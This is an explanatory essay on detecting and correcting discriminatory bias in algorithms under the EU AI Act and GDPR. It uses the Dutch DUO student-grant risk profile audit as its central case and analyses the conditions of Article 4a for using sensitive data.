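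Between 2012 and 2023, DUO used a risk profile to find students who claimed the grant for living away from home while living with their parents. The profile gave higher scores to students in vocational education, younger students and those registered close to their parents. Staff then reviewed the list by hand and decided whom to investigate, often with a home visit. The profile was a simple points system, and *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), an audit that DUO commissioned from the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit, found that it involved no artificial intelligence. Article 10 would therefore probably not cover it, but proxies work the same way in a trained model.

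Journalists prompted the audit by reporting in 2023 that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background. Algorithm Audit could not yet check that link because it had no figures on origin, but it could test two other things.

The auditors first tested whether the risk factors predicted misuse, using random samples of 387 students from 2014 and 293 from 2017, whom DUO had checked regardless of their scores. Age was not significantly linked to misuse, education was significantly linked only in 2014, and distance was consistently linked for certain categories. The auditors then compared students' scores with their chance of a home visit. Students who shared a postcode with their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit, so the manual selection had counted distance a second time.

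This was useful evidence even without data on origin. It showed that two of the three factors lacked a sound basis, which matters for justification, and that staff selected one group of students unusually often, though it could not show who those students were.

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied the missing figures in May 2024. It provided data on the origin of more than 300,000 students, only as totals for groups, so that nobody could identify individuals. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) found that in 2014, compared with students of Dutch origin, students with a non-European migration background were

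- 2.0 times as likely to get a high-risk score,
- 6.2 times as likely to be picked by hand for a check, and
- 3.0 times as likely to receive a home visit that found no misuse.

Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported that the minister had written to parliament that the bias seemed even more pronounced than expected. "Bias" here had its statistical meaning, and the minister explained to the Tweede Kamer that it did not imply deliberate selection by DUO or its staff.

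The official figures also showed how education level and distance from parents acted as proxies for a non-European background. In the two lowest levels of vocational education, 63.3% of grant recipients had a non-European background, against 13.2% at university. The share was over 40% among students living within a kilometre of their parents and about 11% among those more than 50 kilometres away. Students with a non-European background were older on average, so the extra points for youth reduced the disparity but did not eliminate it.

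Such offsetting effects can mislead an auditor. In 2019 students with a non-European background were only 0.9 times as likely to get a high-risk score, but those born in the Netherlands to non-European migrants were still overrepresented among the high-risk cases. DUO often didn't know where the parents of students born outside Europe lived, and it put those students in an "unknown" category. To catch biases that cancel out, Ferrara proposes examining how much each attribute contributed to each person's score and training a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the system treats the groups differently, even if the selection rates are equal.

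Of the students whom DUO found to be misusing the grant in 2014, 86.3% had a non-European background, but DUO had checked this group far more often. The random samples were too small to show whether students in this group were actually more likely to misuse the grant. If DUO had trained a model on its own findings, it would have created the kind of feedback loop specifically covered by point (f).

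The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024 and later announced €61 million in compensation. It told the Tweede Kamer (2024) that type of education had not been a justified criterion, although the Dutch equal treatment act does not protect it as such. In November the data protection authority concluded that DUO had based the factors on "experience and common sense" without objective justification, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. The authority therefore considered the use of the algorithm discriminatory and unlawful, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable. It reached this view even though DUO's checks in 2014 had found misuse in 38.9% of cases, against 3.6% in the random sample.

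Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, later tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without any data on origin. Their software splits people into clusters by repeatedly dividing the cluster whose results vary most. They compared rates of high-risk scores, partly because they knew the true outcome for only 3,179 students. In one cluster, 50% of students had a high-risk score, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. According to official statistics, about 41% of that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

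The result is unsurprising, because the software formed the clusters from the same three factors that DUO had used to calculate the scores, so it was almost bound to find vocational students living near their parents. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that the tool cannot establish discrimination on its own. A hiring company could use it to discover that applicants from certain postcodes rarely succeed, but the company would still need information about ethnic origin to know whether the postcode is a proxy for it.

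## When may sensitive personal data be used to find and correct bias?

The company that tested its ranking tool for bias found that the tool selected 70% of qualified majority applicants but only 40% of qualified minority ones. It could find this only because it knew each applicant's ethnic origin. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, bans the use of such data in principle, but Article 4a of the AI Act lifts that ban for finding and correcting bias, under strict conditions.

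### What the GDPR bans

The ban in Article 9 GDPR covers "special categories of personal data", or sensitive data. According to the notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these are data about someone's race or ethnic origin, politics, religion or philosophy, trade-union membership, genes, health, sex life or sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used to identify a person.

Van Bekkum finds that four of the six characteristics that the EU equality directives protect are on this list: disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The other two, age and gender, are not on it, and neither is social origin. The company can therefore check how its tool treats women or older people without Article 4a, although the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply. It needs Article 4a to check how the tool treats older women from an ethnic minority.

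Guessing people's ethnic origin from their names does not avoid the ban in Article 9 of the GDPR. That article covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, and revealing it is the only purpose of a column marked "probably minority". The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 also covers data from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact, and in 2023 that the deduction need not be correct.

Guessing which group applicants belong to also makes the result less accurate. Suppose the company mistakes 20 of its 80 qualified minority applicants for majority applicants, and 20 of its 400 qualified majority applicants for minority applicants. If the tool selects these people at the same rate as the rest of their real group, the measured selection rates will be 68.5% for the majority and 47.5% for the minority, a gap of 21 percentage points instead of the real 30.

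The ban does not apply if people give explicit consent. But consent must be freely given, and applicants may fear that refusing will count against them. Van Bekkum concludes that this imbalance of power often makes valid consent impossible. The company could instead ask volunteers who are not applying for a job to donate their CVs and state their origin, but these volunteers may differ from real applicants.

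Article 9(2)(g) also allows the use of sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest, on the basis of EU or national law. That law must be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection and provide suitable safeguards. A company can't rely on the public interest without such a law. In early 2025 van Bekkum knew of no national law that authorised the use of sensitive data to correct bias in AI, which left the AI Act as the only possible legal basis.

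### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The original permission, in Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act, covered only providers of high-risk systems, so it left out services such as the Dutch dating app Breeze. Breeze recommended people to each other based on likes from similar users, which can make users from small ethnic groups even less visible. In September 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that Breeze was allowed, and in fact required, to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination.

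Dating apps are not high-risk, however, so Breeze had a duty to correct the bias but no permission under the Act to use the ethnic data it needed. Van Bekkum adds that the bias may have come from the algorithm or from who used the app. In that case, Article 10(5) would have been little help even if it had covered dating apps, because van Bekkum reads it as limited to biases in data sets.

In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) put forward a new Article 4a that would extend the permission to deployers and to all AI systems and models. The Commission also wanted to lower the threshold from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

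*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the extension but opposed the lower threshold. It was written by the European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies accepted that no list of high-risk systems can be complete, and that uncorrected bias may put more people at risk than using sensitive data to find it. But they wanted the use of sensitive data to be strictly necessary in every case and, for systems that are not high-risk, limited to biases with sufficiently serious effects. They also criticised the draft for stating that the permission "may apply" to other systems, because this left unclear whether providers of those systems had a duty to look for bias.

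| | Article 10(5), 2024 | Commission proposal, 2025 | Article 4a, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | "strictly necessary" | "necessary" | "strictly necessary" |
| Deployers, and providers of other systems and models | no permission | "necessary and proportionate" | "strictly necessary" |
| Does the permission oblige the second group to test? | – | unclear | expressly not |

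The authorities did not get the separate limit they wanted for serious effects. Article 4a(2) requires a bias likely to cause one of the three harms in Article 10(2)(f), but one of those harms, "a negative impact on fundamental rights", is broad. In February 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026) included a prediction that cases justifying the permission would be rarer among systems that are not high-risk, but the final recital omits it. The recital does give an example, which the authorities had requested: software that assesses applications for public permits or licences.

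Breeze could now rely on Article 4a(2), and so could an employer that wants to test a ranking tool on its own applicants. Paragraph 2 doesn't refer to data sets, so it should not matter whether the bias comes from the data, the algorithm or the users.

This makes van Bekkum's narrow reading harder to defend for high-risk systems. Providers of these systems must rely on paragraph 1, which refers to the bias examination in Article 10(2). If that examination covers only data sets, the maker of a dating app may use data on ethnicity to test its finished algorithm, but the maker of a hiring tool may not. Legislators can hardly have intended to give the provider of the riskier system less scope to find bias. It is more sensible to read paragraph 1 as also allowing providers to use sensitive data to check a trained system's selections for bias.

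The permission already applies, more than a year before Article 10 does, so that providers can lawfully look for bias while they prepare for the high-risk rules (recital 9 of the amending regulation).

### How strict is "strictly necessary"?

Van Bekkum uses two judgments of the Court of Justice to interpret the phrase. In *Schecke* (2010), the Court found it unnecessary to publish the names of farm subsidy recipients online, because less intrusive measures could still have contributed effectively to the aim. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU directive on storing telephone and internet records because the directive's rules did not limit the interference with fundamental rights precisely enough. Both cases concerned legislation, so they provide a general standard rather than exact instructions for companies.

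To meet the standard, the hiring company must define the bias before it collects any data. "Testing whether the tool selects qualified applicants from this minority as often as others" is precise enough, while "making our tool fair" is too vague. The precise version also makes clear that the company doesn't need to know anyone's religion or health. Van Bekkum expects providers to find this difficult, because methods for preventing discrimination are still immature and the Act does not explain how bias and discrimination relate.

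The company must also limit how much data it uses. Van Bekkum suggests testing on a subsample and using power analysis, a statistical method for finding the smallest sample needed to detect an effect of a given size. If the company has 50,000 old applications and needs only 2,000 to test for bias, it can't justify recording every applicant's origin. But if the sample included only 20 minority applicants, the company would intrude on their privacy and learn almost nothing.

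### The six conditions

Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet all six conditions in paragraph 1. Under condition (a), the company must show that it cannot find and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It has several alternatives to consider first:

- **Invented CVs.** The company can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. This shows whether the tool reacts to names, but not whether it misjudges real applicants because the form has no place for foreign diplomas.
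- **Public statistics.** Figures on ethnic origin by postcode are easy to get, but they describe all residents. Van Bekkum considers them probably unrepresentative of a narrower group, such as people who received a student grant. The same objection applies to job applicants.
- **Totals from a statistics office.** These worked well in the DUO audit, but a private company can't count on a national statistics office to do the same for its applicants.
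- **Synthetic records.** Software can generate artificial applicants who resemble real ones statistically. As van Bekkum points out, it needs a representative sample of real people to do so, and the company may need Article 4a to use that sample.

An alternative rules out the use of sensitive data only if it works "effectively", so a rough indication of bias from invented CVs would not prevent the company from using sensitive data. The company would still be wise to try the alternatives first and keep the results as evidence.

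Conditions (b) and (c) concern security. Condition (b) requires technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art protection, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The company could store applicants' origin in a separate file that its ordinary training software cannot open. Condition (c) requires strict and documented access controls and confidentiality obligations. The company might give only two analysts access and log everything they do, keeping recruiters and sales staff out.

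Condition (d) forbids transmitting the data to "other parties" or giving them access, but the Act doesn't define the term. Taken literally, the condition bars outside auditors and the cloud firms that store many companies' data. The GDPR supports a milder reading, since its definition of "third party" leaves out processors, the firms that handle data only on another company's instructions. But legislators wrote "other parties" instead, and may have meant something wider.

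The literal reading can't be entirely right, because Article 74(12) gives market surveillance authorities full access to testing data. The condition presumably aims to keep sensitive data away from anyone who might use them for their own purposes, and a cloud firm or auditor working as a processor is not allowed to do that. This favours the milder reading, but it is not certain enough to rely on without precautions. The company could encrypt the data with keys that only it holds, and let auditors see totals or work on the company's own systems.

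Cooperation between an employer and its software supplier is a harder problem. Van Bekkum criticised the 2024 text because developers often need to know how a system performs in a particular workplace, yet could not share sensitive data with deployers. Since 2026 employers can test the tool themselves, but condition (d) then binds them too. An employer can tell the supplier that the tool selected 32 of 80 qualified minority applicants, but can't send the records behind those figures. The milder reading would not help, because a supplier that uses the records to improve its own product is no longer only following the employer's instructions. These totals can reveal a gap, but the supplier would need individual records to relabel or reweight its training data.

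Condition (e) requires the company to delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The company can't know that a correction has worked until it repeats the test, so it may reasonably keep the data until then. If it finds no bias, the GDPR's rule on storage limitation requires it to delete the data once it no longer needs them. It can keep the test code and any totals that identify nobody, but without the deleted data, an authority that inspects the tool years later may be unable to recalculate the results.

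Under condition (f), the company must explain in its GDPR records why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough. For the ranking tool, the company might write that tests with invented CVs showed no effect of names on the rankings and that no statistics office could supply totals, and explain how it calculated its sample size.

### Can a company keep monitoring for bias?

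Van Bekkum concludes that legislators deliberately left out bias monitoring, the continuous use of sensitive data to check a system throughout its life. The 2024 text supported this conclusion, since it covered only providers and mentioned only "detection and correction".

The argument is weaker now that the permission extends to deployers, who normally deal only with finished systems. The European Parliament and Council justify the extension partly by pointing to biases that result from deployers' own actions. Nobody can detect those biases before a deployer starts using the system, so for deployers, at least, detection must include checks during use.

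Condition (e) still rules out a permanent file of applicants' ethnic origins, but it doesn't clearly prevent the company from running a new test. If the company retrains its tool every year, it could draw a fresh sample each time, show again that it strictly needs the data, and delete it afterwards. This is slower than continuous monitoring and would miss problems that arise between tests, but it fits the wording of Article 4a.

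### What the GDPR still requires

Article 4a applies "in addition to" the GDPR. Under the amended Article 2(7), the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, "without prejudice to" Article 4a and Article 59, which covers supervised test environments. Together, these provisions mean that Article 4a removes the obstacle in Article 9 GDPR but leaves the GDPR's other rules in place. For example, the company must still tell people what it does with their data, and it has no right to make applicants reveal their origin.

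It also needs one of the legal bases in Article 6 GDPR, which apply to all personal data. The Court of Justice confirmed in a 2023 case on health data that an exception under Article 9 does not replace a basis under Article 6. Van Bekkum considers three besides consent:

- **Legal obligation.** Van Bekkum finds this the most plausible basis, since Article 10(2) obliges providers to examine their data for bias.
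- **A task in the public interest.** This mainly suits public bodies, and it is unclear whether a private company can rely on it.
- **Legitimate interests.** Preventing discrimination is a legitimate interest, but people must be able to expect the use of their data and to object to it. If many do, the sample may no longer be representative.

Van Bekkum's preferred basis does not work for everyone under the 2026 text. The duty in Article 10 does not yet apply, so a provider can hardly rely on it to test a hiring tool today. Article 4a(2) expressly creates no duty for deployers or for providers of other systems. Legitimate interests therefore seem the safer basis for a private hiring company until December 2027, and probably after that too for Breeze or a private employer. This makes the right to object a bigger practical problem than it was in van Bekkum's analysis.

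The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which is hard to ensure for ethnic origin. The Court of Justice has held that no single criterion can determine a person's ethnic origin, which is another reason to distrust guesses based on names. The company could ask people how they identify themselves or apply fixed criteria such as their parents' countries of birth. Van Bekkum considers both approaches compatible with human rights but knows of no established best practice. The company should use the same method before and after correcting the bias, or the two results will not be comparable.

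The EDPB and EDPS stress that data protection authorities are primarily responsible for supervising the use of sensitive data under Article 4a. A company that breaches Article 9 GDPR risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This exceeds the AI Act's maximum for breaching Article 10. The higher fine might lead a cautious company to avoid testing for ethnic bias, but providers of high-risk systems will have to test for it once Article 10 applies.

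The EDPB and the European Commission planned to issue joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act during 2026. It would help if they clarified who counts as an "other party" and which legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR a company should use.

The Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a separate bill that is not part of the July 2026 regulation. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026, when the EDPB and EDPS raised serious concerns about parts of it, according to *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026), a report by the technology lawyers' association SCL. The bill would add an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR for developing and operating AI, but developers would have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they found. The exception would help a company whose training data happen to include a few applicants' health problems,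 but a company that deliberately records ethnic origin to test for bias would still need Article 4a.
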